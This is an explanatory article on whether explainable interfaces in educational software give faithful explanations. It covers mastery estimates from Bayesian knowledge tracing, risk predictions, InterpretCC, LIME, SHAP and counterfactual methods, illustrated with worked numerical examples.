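# Explainable Interfaces in Educational Software and Whether Their Explanations Are Faithful

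## Which decisions are explained, to whom, and what a faithful explanation is

An explainable interface in educational software is a screen that shows a person a computer model's output about a learner and a reason for that output. These models estimate what students know, predict who will fail a course, pick the next exercise and grade written work. The people who read the screens are mostly teachers, students and administrators. Few of them could follow the computation itself, so they depend on the *explanation*, which is what the software presents as the reason for the model's output. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what in the model's computation produced that output. It is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, and many false explanations are plausible.

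### Four kinds of decision

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, sort educational AI into five groups of tasks, from assessing ability to helping teachers. Across these groups, most decisions about individual students that need explaining are of four kinds: mastery estimates, risk predictions, choices of exercise or hint, and grades or feedback.

A mastery estimate is a running guess at whether a student has learned a skill. Teachers who use MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program, can open a report that groups their students by proficiency. Carnegie Learning's *Skill reports group view* defines "proficient" as a 95 per cent probability that the student understands the skill. RiPPLE, a platform for university courses, shows students a similar estimate as a bar chart. Each topic has a bar coloured to show whether the student is novice, proficient or distinguished,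 and a line across the chart marks the cohort average. A question mark in the corner opens an explanation of the method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2022) describes RiPPLE's chart as an *open learner model*. A learner model is the software's running estimate of what a student knows or how the student works, and it is open when the student or teacher can see it.

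Risk predictions concern a whole course or degree. Navigate, an advising product from the company EAB, lists "Predictive Influencers" on each student's page. According to Cal State LA's *Predictive Influencers* (2022), a guide for the university's staff, Navigate marks each influencer (high school grades, say, or the ratio of credits earned to credits attempted) as positive, negative or neutral for its effect on the student's predicted support level. The Open University's *OU Analyse* combines several models, built from demographic data and online activity, to produce a list of students at risk, with "justifications".

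Tutoring software also chooses what a student does next. Khosravi and colleagues describe a system for learning an algorithm in which a student who receives a hint can open tabs headed "Why am I delivered this hint?" and "Why am I predicted to be lower learning?". The second tab leads to explanations of how the software computed the score behind the prediction and how it ranked the hint. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Digital Education Hub, shows a simpler screen from a secondary-school platform. The screen gives one line of text on why the software picked exercise 21, then a fuller justification with a histogram of group data.

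AcaWriter, for example, gives university students feedback on their drafts by labelling sentences with the rhetorical move it has detected, such as a contrast with earlier research. It leaves a sentence unlabelled if it finds no move, and separate messages list moves that are missing from the draft. The labelled sentence is both the feedback and most of the reason for it, whereas a grade alone gives the student much less information.

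The explanation people need depends on what they are about to do. A teacher usually wants to help one student this week, and needs the reasons for that student's output in terms they can compare with what they already know. Pinto and Paquette (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that students may want to know why a platform suggests something so that they can judge the suggestion. Students may also want to contest a result, and European law gives them some help with that. Teachers and students therefore need a *local* explanation, which covers a single output. Administrators more often need a *global* explanation, which covers how the model behaves across many students. Bellas and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who has to find out whether a grading platform is consistently biased against some group. Even a large collection of local explanations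 would not answer that until someone had analysed them.

### Models, features and two routes to an explanation

A *model* is a procedure that turns information about a student into an output such as a probability, a grade or a recommendation. Developers usually fit it to the records of past students. An *input feature* is one piece of that information, such as the number of assignments handed in late or the average quiz mark. Features summarize a student's behavior and can misrepresent it. For example, a student who downloads the lectures and watches them offline may be counted as watching no videos.

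Developers build some models to be *interpretable by design*, so that a person can read the model's own steps as the explanation. Khosravi and colleagues include decision trees, sets of rules and some additive statistical models in this class, but note that a tree with many complex features can grow too large for anyone to understand. Other models, especially deep neural networks, have no readable steps. For these, developers use a *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate method probes the finished model and typically reports a number for each feature. Shapley values are the best-known example.

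Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations from the first route also need to be checked for faithfulness, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to pass the same tests as any other. In language processing, their field, researchers had treated attention weights (numbers inside a network that control how much each word contributes to a step) as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. In education, Pinto and Paquette point out that somebody has to select, label and present even the coefficients of a simple regression to a teacher, and that this presentation can be wrong.

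### An invented risk model

A small, invented model illustrates these definitions. It estimates the risk that a student will fail a course from three yes-or-no features: late work, low quiz marks, and few videos watched.

| Late work or low quiz marks? | Risk if the student watches the videos | Risk if the student watches few videos |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Late work only | 30% | 30% |
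| Low quiz marks only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

The two columns of results are identical, because the number of videos never changes the output.

Now take a student with all three signs. The screen shows a risk of 70 per cent and gives the reason as "late work and low quiz marks". This explanation is faithful, because the model would have given 20 per cent without the late work and 30 per cent without the low quiz marks. Suppose instead that the reason is "watches too few videos". This explanation is unfaithful, because the model would still give 70 per cent if the student caught up on every video. Many teachers would accept it anyway, since the student does skip videos and the videos carry much of the teaching. Even if students who skip videos do fail more often, the explanation misreports the model. Deletion tests use the same idea of removing an input to see whether the output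 changes.

The faithful explanation, "late work and low quiz marks", identifies the right features but omits how they interact. Late work adds 20 points for a student with good quiz marks and 50 points for a student with low ones. If the effects of the two signs simply added up, a student with both would be at 40 per cent, so half of the 60-point rise from the baseline comes from the combination. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, because it approximates the model's reasoning. They therefore want researchers to measure *how* faithful an explanation is for particular models and kinds of input, and to stop looking for a single counterexample that would rule out a method.

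*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models, provides one way to measure faithfulness. It defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that reading it helps people predict what the model will do with similar cases. Someone who has read "late work and low quiz marks" will correctly predict that watching more videos doesn't change the risk, while someone who has read "watches too few videos" will wrongly expect the risk to drop. By this standard the first explanation is good but imperfect, because readers can't predict from it whether fixing the late work alone would bring the risk down to 60 per cent or to 20.

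### Right, convincing, faithful

People who discuss explainable interfaces often confuse whether a decision is right, whether its explanation is convincing, and whether the explanation is faithful.

Whether the decision is right depends on outcomes, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) describes a hypothetical early-warning system tested on 1,000 students, 50 of whom fail a physics exam. The system flags 80 students, of whom 30 fail, and another 20 fail without being flagged. Its accuracy is 93 per cent, but it misses 40 per cent of the students who fail, and only 37.5 per cent of those it flags go on to fail. Explanations do not change these figures, and even a perfectly faithful account of why the system did not flag one of the 20 would leave that student without a warning. If a model outputs probabilities,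 one student's result is weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. A 70 per cent estimate is about right if roughly 70 in 100 such students fail, and checking this requires records of many students.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces readers, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Asking teachers which explanation they prefer therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

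They are just as wary of testing whether people do their work better with the explanations than without. Their counterexample is a made-up system that highlights words in a text as its reasons. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Similarly, if a school trial found that teachers made better decisions using a dashboard with explanations, that would be good evidence that the dashboard was useful but no evidence that its explanations were faithful.

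The best reason to care about faithfulness, even though an unfaithful explanation can be useful, is that a faithful one can expose a bad decision. Suppose the student at 70 per cent submitted work late because they were in hospital, and had an approved extension that the gradebook had no field for. A teacher who reads "late work and low quiz marks" can spot the mistake at once. Without the late-work sign, the model gives 20 per cent. The teacher can set the warning aside and report the fault in the data. If the explanation is "watches too few videos", the teacher talks to the student about videos and the error remains uncorrected.

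The same thing happens with faults in the model itself. Pinto and Paquette imagine a model that labels a student as disengaged *because* the student did well on a problem, a reason no teacher would find plausible. If the explanation is faithful, though, its oddity is evidence that the model is faulty, perhaps because it has picked up noise in its training data. A design team that rewrites strange reasons until teachers like them removes this evidence.

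### From the model to the reader

An explanation can become unfaithful at any step between the model and the reader. The model computes an output, an explanation method derives reasons from the model, a person or program puts those reasons into words, a screen displays some of the words, and the reader interprets them.

At the first link, the explanation may describe the wrong model. If a system combines several models, as OU Analyse does, a reason that comes from only one of them may have little to do with the combined result. A reason computed from last year's version may also have little to do with the current result if the vendor has since retrained the software.

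The explanation method can fail because it simplifies. One common approach fits a simple stand-in model to imitate the complicated one. Khosravi and colleagues caution that the stand-in may match the original on one part of the data and diverge widely on another. Suppose a stand-in for the invented model only adds points: 10 to start, 20 for late work and 10 for low quiz marks. It reproduces three rows of the table exactly. In the fourth row, which holds the students the warning is for, it gives 40 per cent where the model gives 70.

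Misleading wording is harder to notice. "Late work and low quiz marks raised the estimate" describes a calculation, but "This student is failing because of late work" makes a causal claim about the student that the model doesn't support. A person or program writing the explanation may also add the videos merely because the sentence sounds more complete with them.

Limited screen space can also make an explanation incomplete. EAB's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2021) reports that the company's risk model has more than 40 features, while EAB's *Using Navigate Analytics* (2022) describes the influencers page as a way to learn about "some key contributing factors". A short list is not dishonest, and 40 reasons would be too many to read, but every line of a short list can be true while the omitted features contributed most to the score. In the invented case, a screen with space for one reason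 might show only "late work". A teacher would naturally expect the risk to fall back to 10 per cent once the student was up to date, but it would fall only to 20 per cent. Khosravi and colleagues recommend that designers either give the complete explanation or clearly mark what they show as incomplete.

Readers can misunderstand a faithful explanation. A parent may mistake MATHia's 95 per cent for a test score, when it is the model's estimate of the probability that the student has the skill. A teacher may read "late work" as laziness. AcaWriter's designers try to prevent such misreadings with a notice that the tool "does not really understand your writing the way people do". That seems sensible, although it is unclear how many students read such notices.

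### Two frameworks from education research

Khosravi and colleagues set out their version of these distinctions in a framework called XAI-ED (XAI is short for explainable AI). It covers six things for designers to consider: the stakeholders, the benefit to each, how to present the explanation, the class of underlying model, how to design the interface around people, and the pitfalls. The pitfalls are the most useful part here, and include needlessly complex models, inaccurate explanations, incomplete explanations, and sound explanations that users misunderstand. Under "inaccurate", however, the researchers mix two of the three questions. Their main example is a lenient open learner model that overestimates mastery and gives students false confidence. Bars that correctly display this wrong estimate are faithful to the model, so the remedy is a better model. The researchers separately warn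 against designers supplying convincing but incorrect interpretations, which is a problem of faithfulness.

Pinto and Paquette separate the questions further. They describe explanations as mediators between a model and a person, and argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and *intelligible*, meaning that its intended reader can understand it. Intelligibility requires plausibility, and faithfulness requires *stability*, meaning that similar cases should get similar explanations.

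Both preconditions have exceptions. If an implausible explanation is unintelligible and therefore useless, it is hard to see how the disengaged student who did well could be such valuable evidence of a faulty model. The likely answer is that usefulness depends on the reader, as Pinto and Paquette insist, so the same explanation would baffle a student but help a developer. On stability, they concede that an overfitted model might have faithful explanations that are not very stable. This can happen even with the invented model. Two students with late work, one just above the cut-off for low quiz marks and one just below it, are nearly identical, yet the model gives them 30 and 70 per cent for different reasons, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that abrupt change.

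For a long time, few researchers in the field evaluated explanations. Pinto and Paquette cite a systematic review of explainable models for predicting student performance that found no study that had evaluated its explanations. *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, a 2024 review of reviews, likewise found no publication in its collection that discussed how to measure the quality of an explanation. More recently, *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) tested whether feature rankings were stable and faithful in models that estimate what a student knows from a sequence of answers. It covered several datasets and explanation methods.

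## Models simple enough to show as they are

An explanation can go wrong in fewer ways if the model has few enough steps to show them all on a screen. Bayesian knowledge tracing is nearly that simple. Corbett and Anderson introduced it in the 1990s, and tutoring programs still use it to estimate mastery.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing, step by step

The model handles each skill separately and allows only two states: a student knows the skill or doesn't. Since nobody can observe which is true, the software keeps a probability that the student knows the skill and revises it after every answer. The revision depends on four parameters, which developers usually estimate for each skill from the answers of past students:

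- *Prior knowledge* is the probability that a student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- *Learning* is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up at one practice opportunity.
- *Guess* is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.
- *Slip* is the probability that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly.

Some versions add a fifth parameter for forgetting. Without it, a student who has learned a skill keeps it for good.

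Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out the calculations that follow each answer. If p is the current estimate, the software first applies Bayes' rule:

- after a correct answer, p becomes p(1 − slip) ÷ [p(1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess];
- after a wrong answer, p becomes p × slip ÷ [p × slip + (1 − p)(1 − guess)].

It then adds (1 − p) × learning to the new p, because the student may have learned something from the exercise.

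Suppose a skill has prior knowledge 0.40, slip 0.10, guess 0.20 and learning 0.10. A student can get the first exercise right by knowing the skill and not slipping (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36) or by not knowing it and guessing (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). After a correct answer, the estimated probability that the student knows the skill is therefore 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, raising the estimate to 0.775. A wrong answer can come from a slip (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04) or from not knowing the skill and failing to guess (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48). In that case the estimate drops to 0.04 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.077, and the learning step raises it to 0.169.

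The software stops setting exercises on a skill once the estimate passes a threshold, typically 0.95 (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*). In the worked case, three correct answers in a row raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.775, then 0.945, then 0.989, so the student reaches "mastery" on the third.

The software can explain the estimate to the student directly from these numbers: "Your estimate for this skill rose from 40 to 78 per cent because you answered correctly. A wrong answer would have lowered it to 17 per cent." Both statements are faithful, and a teacher with the four parameters could check them on a calculator and work out what the next answer would do. Khajah, in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, contrasts this with deep knowledge tracing, which replaces the four parameters with a neural network. It is unclear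 how that network gets from a student's practice history to its predictions.

A designer can still word the explanation misleadingly, for example by telling a student after the wrong answer, "Your answer suggests a 17 per cent chance that you know this skill." The answer alone suggests about 8 per cent. The other 9 points or so come from the learning step, which gives every student the same 10 per cent chance of learning the skill, whatever they answered.

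### When the parameters don't mean what their names suggest

Reporting the parameters correctly is of little use if their values are arbitrary. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) argued that parameter values can be arbitrary. It gave three sets of parameters, all with learning at 0.10 and slip at 0.05, that predict the same average performance at every practice opportunity. The last two rows of this table apply the update above to those sets.

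| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Chance that the first answer is correct | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Mastery estimate after one correct answer | 100% | 68% | 12% |
| Chance that the second answer is then correct | 95% | 74% | 58% |

The same student with the same correct answer would see a skill bar at 100, 68 or 12 per cent. Beck and Chang calculated that an average student would need 24 practice opportunities to reach mastery under Set 1 and 32 under Set 3.

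They concluded that even large amounts of performance data could not show which set was right. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, showed that under mild conditions the data do determine the parameters. The three sets give the same predictions for the average student, but the bottom row of the table shows that they give different predictions for students whose first answer was correct. Records of individual students can show which of these predictions is right. The average curve can't determine the four parameters because, as van de Sande's *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* points out, it depends on only three quantities.

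In practice, software can still end up with absurd parameters that predict answers about as well as sensible ones. Beck and Chang fitted the model to the records of 360 children who used a reading tutor, treating each of 3,532 English words as a skill. One fit implied that children would need to meet the word "Rome" 5,306 times to master it. Another, which started from reasonable assumptions about how children learn, implied 16 times. Beck and Chang compared the two fits on children whose data they had held back, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). The first fit scored 0.614 and the second 0.620, so predictive accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem. A dashboard built on the first fit would have been faithful to the model while showing an absurd estimate for "Rome".

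Doroudi and Brunskill's 2017 paper calls this *semantic model degeneracy*, meaning that the best-fitting parameters contradict their names. One cause may be that real learning is not a jump from not knowing to knowing. In their 2019 paper, they simulated students who improved gradually and fitted knowledge tracing to their answers. The slip parameter was between 0.41 and 0.45, so under the fitted model a student who "knows" the skill would get more than 40 per cent of exercises wrong. When they fitted one model to slow and fast learners together, the software marked the skill as mastered when slow learners had a 49 per cent chance of answering correctly and fast learners had a 60 per cent chance. A screen showing "Mastered" would correctly report the model's state, but few teachers would use the word for a student who gets half the exercises wrong.

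The threshold can mislead even if students do learn a skill all at once. In another simulation, slow learners had a 5 per cent chance of learning the skill at each exercise and fast learners had a 30 per cent chance, but the software used the same parameters for everyone. Of the students it declared to have mastered the skill, 5.5 per cent of the slow learners and 0.3 per cent of the fast ones had not learned it.

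Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, found a similar problem in a more elaborate readable model, which uses differential equations and has a "forgetting rate" for each topic. The fitted rates closely tracked the difficulty of the topics, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation remained when they shuffled the order of the answers, which destroys any information about forgetting, so it was not evidence that the parameter measured forgetting. The parameter mostly reflected how often students got each topic right, and it would not justify telling a student "You forget this topic quickly." Shuffling is easy, and developers should try it before they show students a parameter under such a name.

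A skill bar also hides uncertainty about the parameters. Most fitting software returns a single best value for each. Pradhan and colleagues instead calculate a range of plausible values. In an example with 100 simulated students, their estimate of mastery before one student's first answer was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the bar could reasonably have shown anything from 34 to 57 per cent. Rounding can cause confusion too, though on a smaller scale. In the worked case, a student with two correct answers is at 0.945. A screen would show this as 95 per cent, but the software would keep setting exercises because the estimate is still below 0.95.

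### InterpretCC

Knowledge tracing needs only a record of right and wrong answers, but risk models often draw on dozens of features, which developers commonly combine with neural networks. In *InterpretCC*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) tried to build interpretability into such a network by restricting which features it can use for each student.

Their design has two variants. In *Feature Gating*, a small network called the gate reads all of a student's features and selects a few, which differ from student to student. Another network makes the prediction from the selected features, with the rest blanked out. On the education data, the gate selected about 10 per cent of 45 features. In *Group Routing*, people first sort the features into named groups, such as effort, regularity and proactivity, and each group has its own sub-network. The gate gives each group a weight, often zero,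 and the prediction is the weighted sum of the sub-networks' outputs.

Swamy and colleagues tested both variants on four online courses. The models used data from the first 40 per cent of each course to predict whether a student would pass. The opaque baseline was a BiLSTM, a neural network that processes the weekly data forwards and backwards. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of passing students and the percentage of failing students that a model classifies correctly.

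| Course | Opaque network | Feature Gating | Group Routing, best grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.8 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Geomatics | 73.0 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| Household water treatment | 73.9 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| African cities | 74.9 | 77.8 | 72.1 |

The Group Routing column shows the best of three feature groupings for each course, which makes the method look better than it would if a developer had to choose one grouping for all four courses. The average would then be about 75, 77 or 78 per cent, depending on the grouping, compared with 76 per cent for the opaque network. Feature Gating doesn't require this choice, and its average is about 81 per cent.

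Another of their experiments on the signal-processing course, with a 97-feature baseline, had less encouraging results. Four sparse versions of Feature Gating raised balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.71–0.77, but ordinary accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76–0.81 and AUC from 0.86 to 0.78–0.82. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off chosen for a warning, so its fall suggests that the sparse versions were somewhat worse at ranking students by risk, and that some of the gain in balanced accuracy came from a cut-off that favoured balanced accuracy.

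For the user study, Swamy and colleagues recruited 56 teachers online and excluded five who did badly on a practice question. The teachers saw predictions for four students from the signal-processing course, each with explanations from four models: the two InterpretCC variants and two older interpretable designs, NAM and SENN. NAM gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results, while SENN forms its own "concepts" from the features. On a scale from 1 to 5, overall satisfaction was 3.78 for Feature Gating, 3.41 for Group Routing, 3.38 for SENN and 3.20 for NAM. Feature Gating scored significantly higher than both older designs on every criterion except completeness, where SENN scored slightly higher.

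Presentation probably explains some of this preference. For Feature Gating, teachers read that the model had used two features, the time between quiz attempts and the total time spent on problems, and saw a graph of each. For SENN, they got a list that began "Concept 3 (-0.21)" and a plot covering 180 combinations of feature and week. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may have influenced the ratings. They also didn't include a post-hoc explanation, so the study doesn't show whether teachers would prefer InterpretCC to one. Like other ratings by readers, these measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

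### Whether the faithfulness is guaranteed

Swamy and colleagues describe the faithfulness of InterpretCC's explanations as guaranteed. Once the gate selects features, only those features can reach the network that makes the prediction. This guarantee is valuable, but it is weaker than what teachers would understand from the text in the study, which said that the model "only used these features to make the prediction".

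The selection doesn't show how the model combined the features. Swamy and colleagues allow the predicting network to be a black box because the explanation is at the level of features. The explanation "late work and low quiz marks" in the invented risk model had the same weakness. The teacher in the study who read "total time spent on problems" couldn't tell whether the student had spent too much or too little. The network might even ignore a feature that the gate let through. When only two inputs are left, a developer can fill this gap by plotting the network's output for every combination of them, which is impossible with 45.

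A harder problem is that the gate takes all the features as input, so a feature it rejects can still affect the result. Suppose a gate in the invented model passes on late work only for students who watch few videos. Two students hand in work late and have good quiz marks. One watches the videos, so the gate blocks late work and the predicted risk stays at 10 per cent. The other doesn't, so the gate passes on late work and the predicted risk is 30 per cent. The second student's screen lists late work as the only feature used, yet watching the videos would have cut the predicted risk to 10 per cent. In Group Routing, rejected features can also change the weights of the remaining groups. Developers could measure how often this happens by changing the rejected features, rerunning the gate and checking whether the prediction changes.

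Swamy and colleagues' test of faithfulness wouldn't detect either problem. They used artificial data for which they knew the features that determined the right answer, and Feature Gating's explanations matched these features with 95 per cent accuracy, against 87 for NAM. This is good evidence that the gate finds relevant features. But the test compares the explanation with the data, not with the model, so a model that relied on the wrong features and accurately listed them would score badly.

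NAM only adds up one number per feature, so a complete list of those numbers shows the whole computation, including how the inputs combine. Teachers liked this design least. It produced 180 numbers per student, but the screen had room for only 15.

### Readable models or post-hoc explanations

Yu and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which interpretable models are often somewhat less accurate, while post-hoc explanations may not reflect how the model produces its predictions. If they are right, a school has to choose between less accurate predictions and explanations that may be unfaithful.

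Simple models for estimating mastery now seem to lose little accuracy. Khajah extended knowledge tracing so that its parameters vary with problem difficulty and student abilities, and the results were within 0.04 AUC of the best models available on seven of eight datasets. Pradhan and colleagues cite comparisons in which adding only the forgetting parameter narrowed the gap to deep models on several datasets. But Khajah's versions are harder to read than the original. A student's bar now depends on several estimated abilities as well as four parameters and a list of answers, so a one-sentence explanation of it has to omit something.

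In risk prediction, how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model depends on its design. On the geomatics course, NAM scored 8 points below the opaque network, and the version of SENN that works with individual features scored 15 points below. InterpretCC mostly matched the opaque network, but the evidence comes from four courses, three training runs per model and one research group.

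The best argument for readable models is that post-hoc explanation methods contradict one another. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), compared five of these methods on the same students and models and found that they systematically disagreed. Expert educators couldn't resolve the disagreement because they differed about which explanations to trust. A readable model doesn't need a separate explanation method, which could be wrong, and a teacher who doubts a figure can ask to see the calculation.

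However, a readable calculation can still be wrong about the student, as in the example of the 5,306 encounters with "Rome", and people may be less inclined to check it because it is simple. Swamy and colleagues argue that in applied settings, an accurate prediction isn't worth losing a useful explanation. That seems too strong for early warnings, where a less accurate model may fail to flag a student who needs help.

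On balance, developers should start with a readable model and switch to an opaque one only after measuring how much less accurate the readable one is for their own students. For mastery estimates, the difference will often be too small to matter. Most schools, however, buy software whose model someone else has already chosen. If that model is opaque, they can get only post-hoc explanations.

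## Explaining an opaque prediction by its inputs

Anyone who can run an opaque model can change a student's record, run the model again and see how the output moves. Post-hoc methods do this many times and summarize the results. Some produce a *feature attribution*, a number for each input that measures how much it moved the output. Others produce *counterfactual explanations*, changes to the record that would have changed the decision. The invented risk model is small enough to work through each method by hand for the student with late work, low quiz marks and few videos watched, whose risk is 70 per cent.

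### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of one record, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient for each of a few features, and presents those coefficients as the explanation.

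The invented student's record has eight versions, since each of the three signs can be present or removed. Suppose each removed sign divides a version's weight by four. The best-fitting sum gives 44 points to late work, 34 to low quiz marks and 0 to videos. This describes the model fairly well near this student, where removing the late work lowers the risk by 50 points and removing the low quiz marks lowers it by 40. The sum fits badly further away, and for a student with no signs it predicts a risk of −9 per cent, while the model predicts 10 per cent.

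Ribeiro and colleagues accept this and ask only for *local fidelity*, meaning that the simple model should match the original in the neighbourhood of one case. But someone has to choose the size of that neighbourhood, and the choice affects the explanation. If all eight versions count equally, the same procedure gives 35 and 25 instead of 44 and 34, and a teacher looking at a bar chart can't tell which choice was made. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a model can be so irregular, even close to the case, that no sum describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result, which seems like the minimum a dashboard should do.

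LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for a student and a starting value. The rule adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

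The prediction for a student with no signs is 10 per cent. The three features can be added in six orders. In three of them, late work comes before low quiz marks and adds 20 points (10 to 30). In the other three, it comes after them and adds 50 (20 to 70), so its average is 35. Low quiz marks add 10 or 40 points, for an average of 25, and videos always add 0. The three averages sum to 60, the full rise from 10 to 70.

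The general formula for the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ { |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! } × { v(S with *i*) − v(S) }

In this formula, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. For late work, the sets are no features (weight 1/3), quiz marks alone (1/6), videos alone (1/6) and both (1/3), so the value is 20/3 + 50/6 + 20/6 + 50/3 = 35.

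But no change to the record moves the risk by 35 points, because Shapley's rule splits the 30 points that come from the combination evenly between the two signs. If the student catches up, the risk would fall to 20 per cent, but a teacher who reads "late work: +35" will probably expect it to fall only to 35.

The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. An older method, Shapley regression values, trains a new model for each subset. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP uses the trained model without retraining it. It *masks* features by replacing their values, runs the model on a sample of masked records, and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but it weights the records so that the coefficients are Shapley values. In the invented case, the six partly masked records get equal weight, and the sum must exactly match the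 model's outputs of 10 and 70. The fit again gives 35, 25 and 0.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, so it can violate the first and third. This is an advantage for SHAP, but the proof takes the values v(S) as given, and they can be defined in several ways.

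### What stands in for a missing feature

A model built for three inputs can't run on two, so an explanation method has to supply a value for the third. Suppose half of the invented class has all three signs and the other half has none.

| What replaces the unknown features | Starting risk | Late work | Low quiz marks | Few videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of a student with no signs | 10 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
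| Values of a classmate picked at random | 40 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Values of a classmate who matches the student on the known features | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same student and the same model. The model never uses videos, but the last row gives them as much credit as late work because, in this class, anyone who watches few videos also has the other two signs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as in the last row, but their practical approximations usually assume that the features are independent, which produces the second row.

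The second row is more faithful than the third, but computing it requires running the model on combinations that nobody in this class has, such as late work with good quiz marks. A real model's output may be close to arbitrary for students unlike any it was trained on. *GRANITE* (2026) treats this choice of masking as one of two sources of disagreement between attribution methods. The other is how the methods count interactions, such as the 30 points that late work and low quiz marks produce together.

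### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose the software warns the teacher whenever the risk is 50 per cent or more. Handing work in on time would lower the invented student's risk to 20 per cent, and raising the quiz marks would lower it to 30 per cent, so either change would remove the warning. Watching more videos would not remove it.

DiCE, short for diverse counterfactual explanations, searches for such changes automatically. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) designed it in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* to find several altered records at once. The search favors records that get the other decision, stay close to the original, and differ from one another, so that the person has more than one option. Users can also rule out changes to features such as age. For the invented student, DiCE should return the two single changes.

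Mothilal and colleagues describe counterfactuals as always truthful about the model, because each one reports an output that the model really gives. They say LIME and SHAP "lie" about the model, since both replace it with a simpler one. That is fair, but a true counterfactual can still leave out a lot. A student who reads only "with better quiz marks you would not have been flagged" doesn't learn that punctual work would also have been enough. Counterfactuals also depend on the threshold. If the software flagged everyone at 25 per cent or more, better quiz marks alone would no longer remove the warning, but the Shapley values would stay the same.

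*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the contrastive explanation method (CEM), which looks for two things. A *pertinent positive* is a smallest set of present features that is enough for the decision. For the invented student, it is late work and low quiz marks together, as neither alone reaches 50 per cent. A *pertinent negative* is an absent feature whose presence would change the decision. For a student with late work only, at 30 per cent, it is low quiz marks, because adding them would bring a warning. The paper's example is a patient with a cough and fever whose lack of chills points to flu rather than pneumonia.

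What counts as "absent" in a student's record isn't always obvious. In the images that Dhurandhar and colleagues used, a black pixel counted as absent. The equivalent for a student might be zero minutes of video, but watching no video is also a behaviour and may be informative.

### Five methods on the same students

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022) compared these methods on real students' click records from five online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university. The records initially covered 75,992 students, but many had dropped out almost at once. The researchers used a simple regression on the first two weeks' grades to identify these students and removed anyone whose predicted chance of failing was above 99 per cent, which left 19,805. For each course, they trained a BiLSTM to predict who would pass. This kind of recurrent network later served as the opaque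 baseline for InterpretCC. The inputs were 42 behavioural features per week, or 420 numbers per student in a ten-week course. Balanced accuracy was above 90 per cent in every course.

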